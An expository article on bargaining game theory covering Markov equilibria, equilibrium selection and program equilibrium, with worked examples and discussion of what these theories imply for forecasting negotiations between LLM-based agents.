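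Even a short memory can allow the other equilibria again. *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games* (Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, 2017) shows that, in a general class of games in which several parties must agree, sufficiently patient players can support immediate acceptance of any agreement with strategies that depend only on the current and previous rounds. But *One-memory in multiperson bargaining* (Okbay, 2012) reports a unique equilibrium in a version of Rubinstein's game with more than two players, under what appears to be the same restriction. Both results can be right only if the games differ or if one-step memory covers different information in each. The prediction may therefore depend on which events from the last round an agent can recall.

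### When each agreement becomes the next status quo

Baron and Ferejohn's game ends when a proposal passes, but many laws and contracts stay in force until someone changes them. *Existence and indeterminacy of Markovian equilibria in dynamic bargaining games* (Anesi and Duggan, 2018) studies bargaining of this kind. Each period starts with a status quo, which is the agreement in force from the period before. A lottery picks an agent to make a proposal, and everyone votes on it. If enough agents accept, the proposal takes effect and becomes the next status quo; otherwise the old agreement stays in force for another period. The process never ends, and the agents receive a payoff in every period.

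A stationary Markov strategy in this model specifies what to propose under each status quo and how to vote on each proposal given the status quo. This is less restrictive than in Baron and Ferejohn's game because the state contains more information. In their game, a failed proposal does not change the state. Here, a proposal that passes changes the status quo, so an agent with a Markov strategy can respond differently depending on what the agents last agreed.

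Anesi and Duggan construct equilibria from a short list of agreements that they call a semi-simple solution. An agent's highest payoff from any agreement on the list is its reward, and any lower payoff from the list is a punishment. The agents that get their reward from an agreement must be numerous enough to pass it. It must also be possible to pair each agreement with an agent that gets its reward from it, without using any agent twice. Every agent must get a punishment from at least one agreement.

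Their example has five agents, majority voting and four agreements, here labelled A to D. The numbers are payoffs per period.

| Agreement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agents that get their reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 |

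If the status quo is on the list, every proposer proposes to keep it, and the agents that get their reward from it vote against any change. If it is not on the list, agents 1 to 4 propose A, B, C and D respectively when the lottery picks them, and agent 5 proposes A. The agents that get their reward from the proposal vote for it, so it passes and stays in force permanently.

Suppose that A is in force, the lottery gives every agent an equal chance of proposing, and someone proposes a new agreement that would give agent 1 a payoff of 2. Accepting would raise agent 1's payoff this period. But the new agreement isn't on the list, so the next proposer would replace it. The replacement has an 80% chance of being A, B or C, which all give agent 1 its usual 1. Agent 4 has a 20% chance of proposing next, and it would choose D, which gives agent 1 nothing from then on. Agent 1 therefore expects 0.8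 per period after the first.

With a discount factor δ, accepting is worth the equivalent of 2(1 − δ) + 0.8δ per period, compared with 1 for keeping A. When δ = 0.9, accepting is worth 0.92, so agent 1 votes no. It would accept only if δ were below about 0.83. Agents 2 and 3 face the same 20% risk of losing everything, so if no proposal can give them more than 2 either, they also vote no, which makes three votes against the change. Agent 4, which gets nothing under A, would support almost any alternative but can't get enough votes.

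The agents in this equilibrium respond to the status quo and ignore the history before it. An agent keeps its reward if it helps to defend the current agreement, but risks being left out of the next coalition if it helps to overturn it. Anesi and Duggan prove that if the agents are patient enough, every semi-simple solution can serve as the set of lasting agreements in some stationary Markov perfect equilibrium.

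When the agents are dividing money, such lists are easy to make. The starting point can be any division of $100 that gives every agent something, such as $50, $20, $15, $10 and $5. Five versions of this division each take $4 from a different agent and give $1 to each of the other four. Each version gives four of the five agents their reward, so the versions form a semi-simple solution. If the lottery gives all five agents an equal chance, the formula in Anesi and Duggan's proof shows that a discount factor of 0.99 is high enough. The agents will then settle permanently on a division that leaves each of them within $4 of their starting share. Taking 40 cents from one agent and giving 10 cents to each of the others keeps everyone within 40 cents, but requires a higher discount factor (0.999 is enough). Since the starting division was arbitrary, there are equilibria close to every other division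 too.

For agreements about other things, Anesi and Duggan's theorem needs a condition on preferences. The condition concerns a group that could lose any one member and still pass a proposal, such as four agents out of five under majority rule. Small changes to the terms must be able to raise or lower each member's payoff independently of the others'. (Mathematically, the gradients of the members' payoff functions must be linearly independent, and must stay so when any outsider replaces one particular member.) For typical preferences, almost all possible agreements meet this condition if there are at least as many adjustable terms as agents in the group. Near any agreement that meets it, sufficiently patient agents have a continuum of stationary equilibria, with different sets of lasting agreements.

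The theorem does not apply if any agent has a veto, so it does not cover a contract between two parties, where each can block a change. Committees with a veto player may also be more predictable. In Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, the division moves over time towards one where the veto player has everything, regardless of the players' patience or the initial division.

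The number of issues also matters. If agents vote by majority on a single number, such as a price, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own favourite, no semi-simple solution exists. Zápal's *Simple Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Spatial Legislative Bargaining* studies bargaining in which agents judge policies by how far they are from an ideal point. It finds that the equilibrium is generally unique among those that use a particular simple kind of strategy, but more complicated Markov strategies might add others.

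### One equilibrium among many

Before Anesi and Duggan's result, most researchers who studied a moving status quo constructed one Markov equilibrium and worked out its properties. In the best-known example, by Kalandrakis (2004), three players divide a fixed budget every period by majority vote. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), play in his equilibrium converges to a rotating dictatorship, where each period's proposer takes the whole budget and the proposal passes without delay.

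A proposal to take everything can pass because another player has nothing to gain by rejecting it. Suppose player 1 took all $100 last month and player 2 proposes to take it all this month. Player 3 gets nothing this month either way, and next month's proposer will take everything however player 3 votes now. Player 3 therefore has no reason to object, and the proposal passes with the votes of players 2 and 3.

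A variant of Anesi and Duggan's theorem covers this game too, so if the three players are patient enough, they could also settle permanently on a division close to $33.33 each. Over many months, a player would average about the same amount in both equilibria, but in any single month it would get either $100 or nothing in one and about $33 in the other. A forecaster who knows that the players use Markov strategies therefore still can't say what next month's division will be. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, find more Markov equilibria in a similar model. Some have bare majorities and some have coalitions of everyone, and not all of them are efficient.

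Anesi and Duggan conclude that constructing one equilibrium does little to predict outcomes. When a researcher varies a parameter and reports how the outcome changes, the result may come from the choice of equilibrium and tell us little about the players' incentives in general. They show in a companion paper that discarding equilibria with wasteful agreements doesn't solve the problem, because a continuum of efficient equilibria remains.

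*Dynamic Legislative Policy Making* (Duggan and Kalandrakis, 2010) adds small random shocks to preferences and the status quo. It gives conditions under which each equilibrium leads to a single long-run probability distribution over outcomes. A forecaster could use that distribution, but would first have to know which equilibrium the players are in.

### A seller that does not know the buyer's value

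The Markov assumption also greatly affects the price when two agents bargain with private information. Suppose the item costs the seller $100, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be any amount from $100 to $200. Only the seller makes offers, and it can keep making them indefinitely. The state now includes the seller's belief about the buyer's value, because each refusal makes a high value less likely.

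If the seller could make only one offer, it would ask $150. Half of all possible buyers would accept, so the seller's expected profit would be $25. If the seller can make repeated offers, it will want to lower the price after a $150 offer fails, and a buyer that expects this has a reason to wait. In a stationary equilibrium, the buyer's decision depends only on its value and the current price, and the seller's next price depends only on its belief about the buyer's value.

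This example has an exact solution. If both agents have discount factor δ, let s = √(1 − δ). The seller's opening price is

100 + 100 · s / (1 + s)

and after each refusal the seller divides the part above $100 by 1 + s. With δ = 0.9, it asks $124.03 and then $118.25. A buyer with a value of $175.97 would gain about $51.95 by accepting the first price and $57.72 by accepting the second. The later gain is worth 0.9 × $57.72 ≈ $51.95 now, so this buyer is indifferent. Buyers with higher values accept at once, and those with lower values wait.

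| Discount factor per round | Opening price | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $124.03 | $12.01 |
| 0.99 | $109.09 | $4.55 |
| 0.9999 | $100.99 | $0.50 |

Being able to make offers quickly therefore hurts the seller. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist selling a durable good would compete with its own future prices. *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1986) proves a general version for stationary equilibria.

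*Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* (Ausubel and Deneckere, 1989) showed that a seller making frequent offers can earn almost the full $25 if strategies may depend on the history. The seller opens near $150 and lowers its price very slowly. If it cuts the price faster than planned, the buyer expects the seller to follow the stationary equilibrium from then on and refuses to pay much more than $100. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a seller that departed from the plan at the start would expect to earn only about 50 cents, so it keeps to the plan. The planned price has to keep falling, because a seller that expected no further sales would have nothing to lose by cutting it.

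This strategy works because some possible buyers value the item at barely more than it costs. If the lowest possible value were $110, the seller could end the talks at any time by asking $110, and would do so after a limited number of rounds. The agents could then reason backwards from that round. Gul and colleagues found that the equilibrium is generally unique in this case, even without the stationarity assumption. To forecast the price, an observer therefore needs to know both what the seller believes about the buyer's lowest possible value and whether the seller's strategy depends on past prices.

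### Can theory justify the assumption?

A sharper forecast is useful only if agents use Markov strategies. Maskin and Tirole argued in 2001 that these are the simplest strategies consistent with rational behaviour. They also appealed to the principle that minor causes should have minor effects. By that principle, a past event that no longer affects what anyone can do or gain should not have a large effect on what they do next.

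The moving status quo is an awkward case for the second argument. In the example with five versions of a division, the agents permanently keep any version on the list. If the status quo differed from one of these versions by one cent, the agents would replace it in the next period, and a different agent might then lose $4. A tiny difference in the state can therefore have a lasting effect even though every strategy is Markov.

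The assumption can also exclude behaviour that a forecaster would want to predict. In the example of the supplier that can suspend a service, a suspension leaves the state unchanged, so only the equilibrium without suspensions is Markov. For the same reason, the assumption rules out strikes in Fernandez and Glazer's model of wage bargaining.

Another defence is that players dislike complicated strategies. *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* reports in a footnote that Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000) showed that assuming stationarity loses nothing in that case. The idea is that a threat an agent never has to carry out complicates its strategy without raising its equilibrium payoff. An agent that slightly prefers simple strategies drops the threat, and the equilibria that relied on it disappear. This argument suits a designer who has to write and maintain every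 rule by hand. It is less persuasive for an LLM agent, which usually receives the whole transcript and may need extra instructions to ignore it.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) use limited memory to defend the Markov assumption in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*. They consider games in which players move one at a time and at most one player remembers past events indefinitely. If small, private random shocks also affect each player's payoffs, only Markov equilibria remain.

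Suppose an old event no longer affects anyone's payoffs, and one player is the last who can still observe it. Later players can't react to the event, so this player's best choice doesn't depend on it. The player could let the event decide between two equally good actions, but even a tiny shock would make one of them better. The last observer therefore ignores the event. The player before then has no reason to consider it either, and the same argument applies to every earlier player.

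This reasoning fits a legislature with regular elections. In Baron and Ferejohn's game, the discount factor may partly reflect the chance of re-election, and new members may not know whom they are supposed to punish. The reasoning doesn't fit two companies whose agents negotiate every month and keep complete logs, because both sides can always look up what happened in earlier negotiations.

### Evidence from human bargainers

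In laboratory experiments, the stationary equilibrium predicts one-off majority bargaining fairly well. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer's 2003 experiment, the first test of Baron and Ferejohn's game without a fixed end. When five-member committees voted on each proposal immediately, they agreed without delay and most often formed the smallest possible majority. Proposers got more than anyone else, but even after playing many times they got much less than the theory predicts. In a later experiment, about 90% of votes matched the rule of accepting any offer worth at least as much as waiting.

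Letting the members talk first brought the results closer to the theory. In private messages, members who weren't proposing competed for a place in the majority by offering to accept less and less, and proposers' shares rose. Under a unanimity rule, members talked mostly in public and about fairness, and the divisions became more equal.

The predictions are less accurate when one agreement affects the next. In a version of Kalandrakis's game that Battaglini and Palfrey ran in 2012, three-member committees that could choose any split often divided the money equally. In a follow-up by Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, one member almost never took everything when the members couldn't communicate. Most agreements gave something to all three, and less than a third relied on a bare majority. Private messages raised the share of bare majorities to nearly half, while a public chat practically eliminated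 them. The rules and payoffs didn't change, so a forecaster also needs to know who can talk to whom.

Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2016), in *Persistence of Power*, tested the assumption more directly. In their experiments, a committee divided a new budget in every cycle, and in one version the members then voted on whether to keep the current proposer. Members with stationary strategies can't reward a generous proposer, so the theory predicts that they will always vote for a replacement, but proposers often kept the role from cycle to cycle. Coalitions also tended to keep the same members and shares, and people punished or rewarded each other for their behaviour in earlier cycles. Agranov and colleagues added risk aversion, concern for fairness and differences between players to the stationary model, but none of these reproduced the results.

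Other experiments support using Markov equilibria for the weaker purpose of predicting the direction of a change. When Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey required more votes to pass a budget, committees invested more in a shared public good, as the Markov equilibrium predicts, although in early rounds they invested more than it predicts. Agranov and colleagues cite similar successes in experiments on competing firms and on shared resources. They also cite many studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. The Markov prediction is that nobody ever cooperates, but most people use strategies that depend on what the other player did before.

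The players in the budget experiments may have needed little memory to behave as they did. Agranov and colleagues show that equilibria with long-serving proposers and stable coalitions exist if players remember only who most recently departed from expected behaviour. A forecaster could add this fact to the state and keep most of a Markov model's simplicity, but the model would again have several equilibria.

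## Which of several equilibria are AI agents likely to reach?

Many bargaining games have several equilibria even when the agents use Markov strategies. Theories of equilibrium selection are attempts to narrow these down using facts that a description of the game usually leaves out, such as what the agents have read, which past deals they remember, or how likely each is to be stubborn. These theories assume that the agents will reach some equilibrium.

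### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who can't communicate often coordinate on an option that stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Every match is an equally good equilibrium, but people tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. In Nash's demand game, where both parties name their demands at once, the equal split is a focal point.

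Which outcome stands out depends on what the agents know. In the running example, only agents that know both the seller's cost of $100 and the buyer's value of $200 can tell that $150 splits the surplus equally. Agents that know only their own limits might settle on a listed price, or on the midpoint between their opening offers, which is $160 if the seller opens at $190 and the buyer at $130.

LLM agents may share focal points because their models learned from much the same text, in which people often split the difference and favour round numbers. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they were competitive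 with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the best answer sometimes depended on cultural context.

Models from the same family agreed much more than a mixed group did. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the list was shuffled. A prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised mixed groups of models to the human level of agreement or above it.

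Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which two players separately decide who should get each of several disks on a board. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if not, both receive a penalty. Any assignment is a Nash equilibrium if both players choose it, so ten disks give 1,024 equilibria. Playing against the recorded choices of university students, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. With the basic prompt, it earned 28.5 on average and the students earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about the same, but the students facing it earned only 18.8. Coordination is easier on this board than in most price negotiations, which have no equivalent of the nearer player.

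A forecaster who relies on focal points has to know which outcomes stand out to both agents. Aharon and colleagues show that there may be no unique focal point if different outcomes stand out to each agent.

### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between equilibria from the payoffs alone in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Suppose agents playing the demand game have two conventions for dividing $100, one that splits it evenly and one that gives the seller $70 and the buyer $30.

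| | Buyer demands $50 | Buyer demands $30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller demands $50** | Seller $50, buyer $50 | Seller $50, buyer $30 |
| **Seller demands $70** | No deal | Seller $70, buyer $30 |

Under the 50:50 convention, a seller that switches alone loses $50 and a buyer that switches alone loses $20, so the product of the losses is 1,000. Under the 70:30 convention, the losses are $20 and $30, and the product is 600. The convention with the larger product risk-dominates the other, so the theory selects 50:50.

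The products measure how unsure each side can be about the other's demand before it should abandon the convention. Under 50:50, the seller should switch to demanding $70 only if it thinks the buyer is more than 71% likely to demand $30, and the buyer should switch to $30 only if it thinks the seller is more than 40% likely to demand $70. Under 70:30, the seller should switch to $50 only if it thinks the buyer is more than 29% likely to demand $50, and the buyer should switch to $50 only if it thinks the seller is more than 60% likely to demand $50. The thresholds add up to 111 percentage points for 50:50 and 89 for 70:30.

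Changing what one side gets without a deal can reverse the theory's selection. Suppose the conventions are prices of $150 and $130, and a buyer that fails to make a deal can get the item elsewhere for $160, an option worth $40 to it. At $150, the buyer now loses only $10 by demanding too much, and the product of the two sides' losses is 20 × 10 = 200. At $130, the product is 30 × 20 = 600, so the theory selects $130.

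A forecaster therefore needs to know what each side gets without a deal and which conventions the agents might follow. With three or more candidate equilibria, pairwise comparisons can be circular in some games, so Harsanyi and Selten had to add a further procedure. The theory is most convincing when the agents start out unsure about each other. If two copies of one model both expect 70:30, they have little reason to abandon it, even though 50:50 is safer.

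### Doubt about the size of the surplus

Nash selected an equilibrium in the demand game by making both sides slightly unsure how much there was to divide. Suppose the surplus is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $1, and that the seller demands $70 and the buyer $27.56. The demands then fit within the surplus 99.3% of the time.

If either side asks for ten cents more, that chance falls by about 0.23 percentage points. The extra risk costs the seller 16 cents on average, more than it would gain, so the seller should ask for less. The same risk costs the buyer only 6 cents, so the buyer should ask for more. The only equilibrium is for both to demand about $48.78. As the doubt shrinks, the demands approach $50 each. With other disagreement outcomes or attitudes to risk, the same argument leads to the Nash bargaining solution.

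Some kinds of uncertainty about the surplus still leave many equilibria, though. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be any amount from $95 to $105. Demands that total $95 can always be met, and asking for ten cents more adds a 1% risk of failure. A party that stands to gain at least $10 has no reason to take that risk, so every division of the $95 that gives both sides at least $10 is an equilibrium.

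LLM agents don't always respond to the same offer in the same way, so they could create the smooth uncertainty that Nash's argument requires. A forecaster with access to an agent can measure how much its responses vary by repeating the offer. But the argument also requires each agent to know the odds and to respond to a change of a fraction of a percentage point, and an agent that favours round numbers may not respond to such small changes.

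### Conventions learned from past deals

In H. Peyton Young's 1993 model, agents learn from precedent. In each round, a seller and a buyer drawn from large populations play the demand game. Each looks at a random sample of recent deals and makes the demand that would have done best against the other side's demands in that sample. Occasionally an agent demands something else by mistake. Once every deal on record is the same, only these mistakes can change the convention.

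Suppose 50:50 and 70:30 are again the only conventions, and each agent samples 12 deals. Under 50:50, a buyer switches to demanding $30 if more than 40% of the sellers in its sample demanded $70, which takes at least five errors. Under 70:30, a seller switches to demanding $50 if more than 29% of the buyers in its sample demanded $50, which takes at least four. If 1% of demands are errors of this kind, about one sample in 13 million contains five or more, and about one in 215,000 contains four or more. The population therefore spends nearly all its time at 50:50.

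A convention is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the error rate approaches zero. When agents can demand any whole number of dollars, conventions usually change in small steps. A seller that normally gets $70 will settle for $69 if more than one in 70 of the buyers in its sample demanded $31, because a failed deal would cost it $70 and giving way costs $1. A buyer that normally gets $30 will settle for $29 only if more than one in 30 of the sellers in its sample demanded $71. The side that gets more gives way more easily, so 50:50 is the hardest division to change. Young proved that if demands can vary in small enough steps, the stochastically stable division is close to the Nash bargaining solution.

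He also found that the side with the larger sample does better, because a few errors are less likely to sway it. If sellers sample 200 deals and buyers 100, the stable price is about $166.67.

These results depend on how agents learn and on the rules of the game. *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) found that two models of learning lead to different conditions for stability. If the agents must name exactly the same price to make a deal, the process selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For the risk-averse buyer in the earlier example, the price would be about $162, compared with $167 under Nash's solution.

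Agents that consult a marketplace's past deals, or whose owners retrain them on its logs, fit Young's model fairly well. To apply it, a forecaster needs to know which records each side sees and how long a change of convention is likely to take. If a change requires a one-in-13-million coincidence, the first convention may last as long as the marketplace does, and current prices are then a better guide than the stochastically stable price.

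### A reputation for stubbornness

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) assumes that each side has some chance of being stubborn, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. A flexible agent can pretend to be stubborn, but it reveals its flexibility as soon as it makes a different offer. The paper proves that when both sides can make offers frequently, revealing flexibility amounts to accepting the other side's demand. Bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

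Suppose the seller insists on $70 of a $100 surplus, the buyer insists on $60, and delay costs each of them 10% a day. A seller that concedes gets $40, so waiting another day costs it about $4. If the buyer concedes that day, the seller gets $70, which is $30 more. The seller is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when the buyer concedes at a rate of 4/30, or about 13.3% a day. A flexible seller would concede at once if that rate were lower and keep waiting if it were higher.

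In general, let αs and αb be the shares that the seller and buyer insist on, and rs and rb the rates at which they lose value over time. Then

buyer's concession rate = rs · (1 − αb) / (αs + αb − 1)

and the seller's rate follows by swapping the letters s and b. Here it is 10% a day.

Only flexible agents concede, so the longer an agent holds out, the more likely it seems to be stubborn. If each side starts with a 1% chance of being stubborn and concedes at these rates, a buyer still holding out after 34.5 days would be certain to be stubborn, as would a seller after 46.1 days. In equilibrium, both sides must reach certainty on the same day. Otherwise, once one side was certain to be stubborn, the other would concede immediately if it was flexible. A flexible agent on the first side would therefore stop conceding shortly before that point and wait for the other to give in.

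The seller is behind, so it has to catch up by conceding at the very start with a probability of 68%, using the formula in Levin's (2006) lecture notes, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*. A flexible seller can expect to gain $40, and a flexible buyer about $50.50.

If the seller's chance of being stubborn rises from 1% to 5%, the buyer becomes the weaker side and concedes at the start with probability 46%. The seller's expected gain rises to about $53.70, and the buyer's falls to $30. The demands and the costs of delay are the same as before, so the whole change comes from the buyer's belief about the seller.

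As both agents' probabilities of being stubborn shrink towards zero together, the side with the lower concession rate almost always gives in immediately. Demanding more lowers an agent's concession rate, so a flexible agent has a reason to imitate a stubborn type with a moderate demand. If many demands are possible, the seller's share approaches rb / (rs + rb). This is the same split as in Rubinstein's model with very fast offers, but here it doesn't depend on the order or timing of offers, as long as both agents can make them often.

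Delay can waste much of the surplus when stubbornness is more likely or few demands are possible. If both sides insist on $70 and are equally patient and equally likely to be stubborn, neither has to concede at the start, and a flexible agent expects only $30. About $40 of the surplus is lost to waiting. Permanent deadlock is still rare because it happens only if both agents are stubborn. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, the probability of deadlock is one in 10,000.

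Sometimes one side can also force a resolution, for example by going to court. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) model opportunities to do this as arriving at random. When only one side has them and stubbornness is very unlikely, their arrival rate replaces the discount rate in Abreu and Gul's formula if the arrival rate is higher. For AI agents that lose almost nothing by waiting, the right to call in an arbitrator may therefore affect the price more than interest rates do.

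An owner can easily make an AI agent stubborn by fixing its price in code, but many will prefer to give it an opening price and a secret floor. Abreu and Gul acknowledge that their result may fail if a type demands one share but would accept 80% of it. The other side then has a reason to try a lower offer, and the order and timing of offers can matter again.

### Agents trained apart

Equilibrium selection can fail if two developers train their agents to follow different ideas of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), using a simple game in which two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose B or S.

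| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total is larger if both choose B, but the worse-off player gets more if both choose S. Deciding between B and S with a coin toss that both can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product that Nash's solution uses. Two players who both want to be fair can therefore choose differently and get nothing.

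Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two reinforcement learning methods. One was a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and to punish a partner that doesn't cooperate. The other, LOLA, accounts for how the agent's behaviour will affect its partner's learning, and has no explicit welfare measure. They then paired agents from separate training runs.

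In two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these pairs usually cooperated. In two games with several ways to cooperate, pairs with the same welfare measure did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different measures generally did much worse. In the B-or-S game, LOLA reached different outcomes in different training runs, so two developers could produce incompatible agents even if they used the same method.

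The more complicated of these games takes place on a grid with two kinds of coin. The players have to work together to collect one kind, and one player gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a coin of the other kind. The players get the highest total by always collecting the shared coins, but they can make their gains more equal by letting the disadvantaged player take some coins of its own colour. Each tit-for-tat agent tried to maximise either the total or a measure that also penalised inequality, or could switch between the two. A score of 1 in the table means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the measures, and 0 means cooperation failed.

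| First agent's aim | Second agent: total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Can switch** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation nearly collapsed in one of the two mismatched pairings, which scored 0.12, while the reverse pairing scored 0.92. This is probably because the agents clash only when each insists on the norm that favours it. The tit-for-tat agents in this game sometimes mistook a partner's different norm for cheating and punished the partner.

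Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for a policy that can switch between norms. Before punishing its partner, an agent with such a policy checks whether the partner is following another norm on its list. If so, it picks a norm from the list at random and tries again. Making the second agent adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first agent adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no norm in common.

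But other agents can exploit this flexibility. An adaptive first player whose partner insists on S ends up choosing S and gets 2 per round instead of 4. A developer that expects its agent to meet flexible ones therefore has a reason to make it stubborn, but two stubborn agents with different norms get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues prove that better design can't fully remove this trade-off. Suppose the first player's policy belongs to an equilibrium where both choose B, and the second's to one where both choose S. The first player's policy can get at most 2 per round, the amount it would get by giving in to the second, because otherwise the S equilibrium would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can get at most 1. A policy that exceeds these limits against other norms is no longer an equilibrium policy, so some partner can exploit it.

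The agents in these experiments were small networks that knew each other's rewards exactly. The researchers discarded some training runs, including some meant to maximise the total reward that instead learned the equal outcome. The scores show how much agents can lose from a mismatch, but not how often commercial agents will have one. Models trained on similar text may have more similar norms, especially if they are from the same family, but their owners' prompts can still differ.

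People's norms also vary with upbringing. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* cites experiments in which one person offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western students offered 42–48% on average, whereas the averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Torges argues that AI agents with different norms can't reliably negotiate over which one to use, because each norm favours one of them and the choice is itself a bargaining problem. However, agents may not have different norms if many developers adopt the same third-party bargaining software.

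### Where the theories disagree

If the agents are equally patient, remember equally many deals and get nothing without an agreement, all five theories point to $150 in the running example. An experiment under these conditions can't show which theory is right. The predictions come apart when one condition changes. (The reputation column assumes that stubbornness is very unlikely and that many demands are possible.)

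| Change to the example | Focal point | Risk dominance or smoothing | Learning from past deals | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs the seller 10.5% a day and the buyer 22.3% | $150 | $150 | $150 | $168 |
| The buyer can get the item elsewhere for $160 | $150 or $160 | $130 | $130 | $150 |
| Sellers sample twice as many past deals as buyers | $150 | $150 | $167 | $150 |

Patience matters only in the reputation model because the other theories concern a single round of demands, where nobody can wait. A forecaster should take the $168 seriously if the agents exchange offers over several days, but can ignore patience if each agent submits one sealed demand.

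The $160 alternative has no effect in the reputation model because, as in Rubinstein's, the buyer's threat to leave is not credible. In a single round of demands, though, mismatched demands force the buyer to go to the other shop, so the alternative lowers the buyer's risk and the price.

### Which inputs can an observer measure?

Focal points are unusually easy to study in LLM agents. An observer with access to the same model and prompt can describe a negotiation to the model hundreds of times and count how often it outputs each price. A human negotiator can't be tested this way because their first answer would influence the second. An outsider who knows only the model family can run the same test with several plausible prompts, but the results could be useless if the agent's actual prompt includes an instruction such as "never go below $170".

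To use risk dominance or smoothing, a forecaster needs to know both sides' gains and what each side gets if they don't agree. A marketplace operator may know this, but a counterpart usually doesn't. To use Young's model, a forecaster needs to know which past deals the agents can draw on. The operator knows which deals are public, but only the owners know what else their agents have stored.

The chance that an agent is stubborn is harder to estimate. If an agent eventually concedes, an observer can tell from the log that it was flexible. But if the other side conceded first, the observer can't tell whether the agent would have conceded later. Flexible agents also imitate stubborn ones, so counting firm opening demands would overestimate the number of stubborn agents. An observer with access to the agent can test it by refusing every offer until it concedes or the session ends.

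Developers can look for conflicting norms before deployment by pairing their agent with other companies' models in games where different ideas of fairness favour different outcomes. They need to test each pair twice, swapping roles the second time, because the mismatched agents in the coin game scored 0.92 in one arrangement and 0.12 in the other.

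## Will agents that can make binding commitments be in equilibrium at all?

All five theories of equilibrium selection assume that each agent ends up with a strategy that is best against what the other will actually do. A small game shows how much a forecast can depend on this assumption. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent are dividing a $100 surplus, and each must commit to demanding $70 or $30 without seeing the other's demand.

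| | Buyer demands $70 | Buyer demands $30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller demands $70** | No deal | Seller $70, buyer $30 |
| **Seller demands $30** | Seller $30, buyer $70 | Seller $30, buyer $30 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one agent demands $70 and the other $30, so the talks never fail. In a third, each agent chooses between the two demands at random. Demanding $30 always earns $30, while demanding $70 earns $70 only if the other agent demands $30. The two demands earn the same on average if the other agent demands $30 with probability 3/7, so each agent demands $70 with probability 4/7. The talks fail when both demand $70, which happens with probability 16/49, or about 33% of the time.

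Now suppose each agent thinks the other is equally likely to demand $70 or $30. Demanding $70 is then worth $35 on average, more than the $30 guaranteed by the low demand, so both agents demand $70 and the talks always fail. If each instead thought the other was 60% likely to demand $70, the high demand would be worth only $28. Both would ask for $30, and the talks would always succeed but leave $40 unclaimed. Each agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, but neither pair is in equilibrium because those beliefs are wrong.

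### Programs that read each other

Software can make commitments that might prevent such a breakdown. An agent could show the other side its code, including instructions that depend on the other side's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the programs can read each other's text before they act. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

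In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does better by keeping their own closed, whatever the other does. If both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate by opening their disk space. A programmer who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and ends up worse off.

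Tennenholtz proved that programs can use the same method to sustain any payoffs the players could produce with independently chosen strategies, as long as each player gets at least its minimum. This minimum is what a player can secure even when the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. If bargainers can demand any share of the $100, each can hold the other to zero by demanding all of it, so every division is a program equilibrium.

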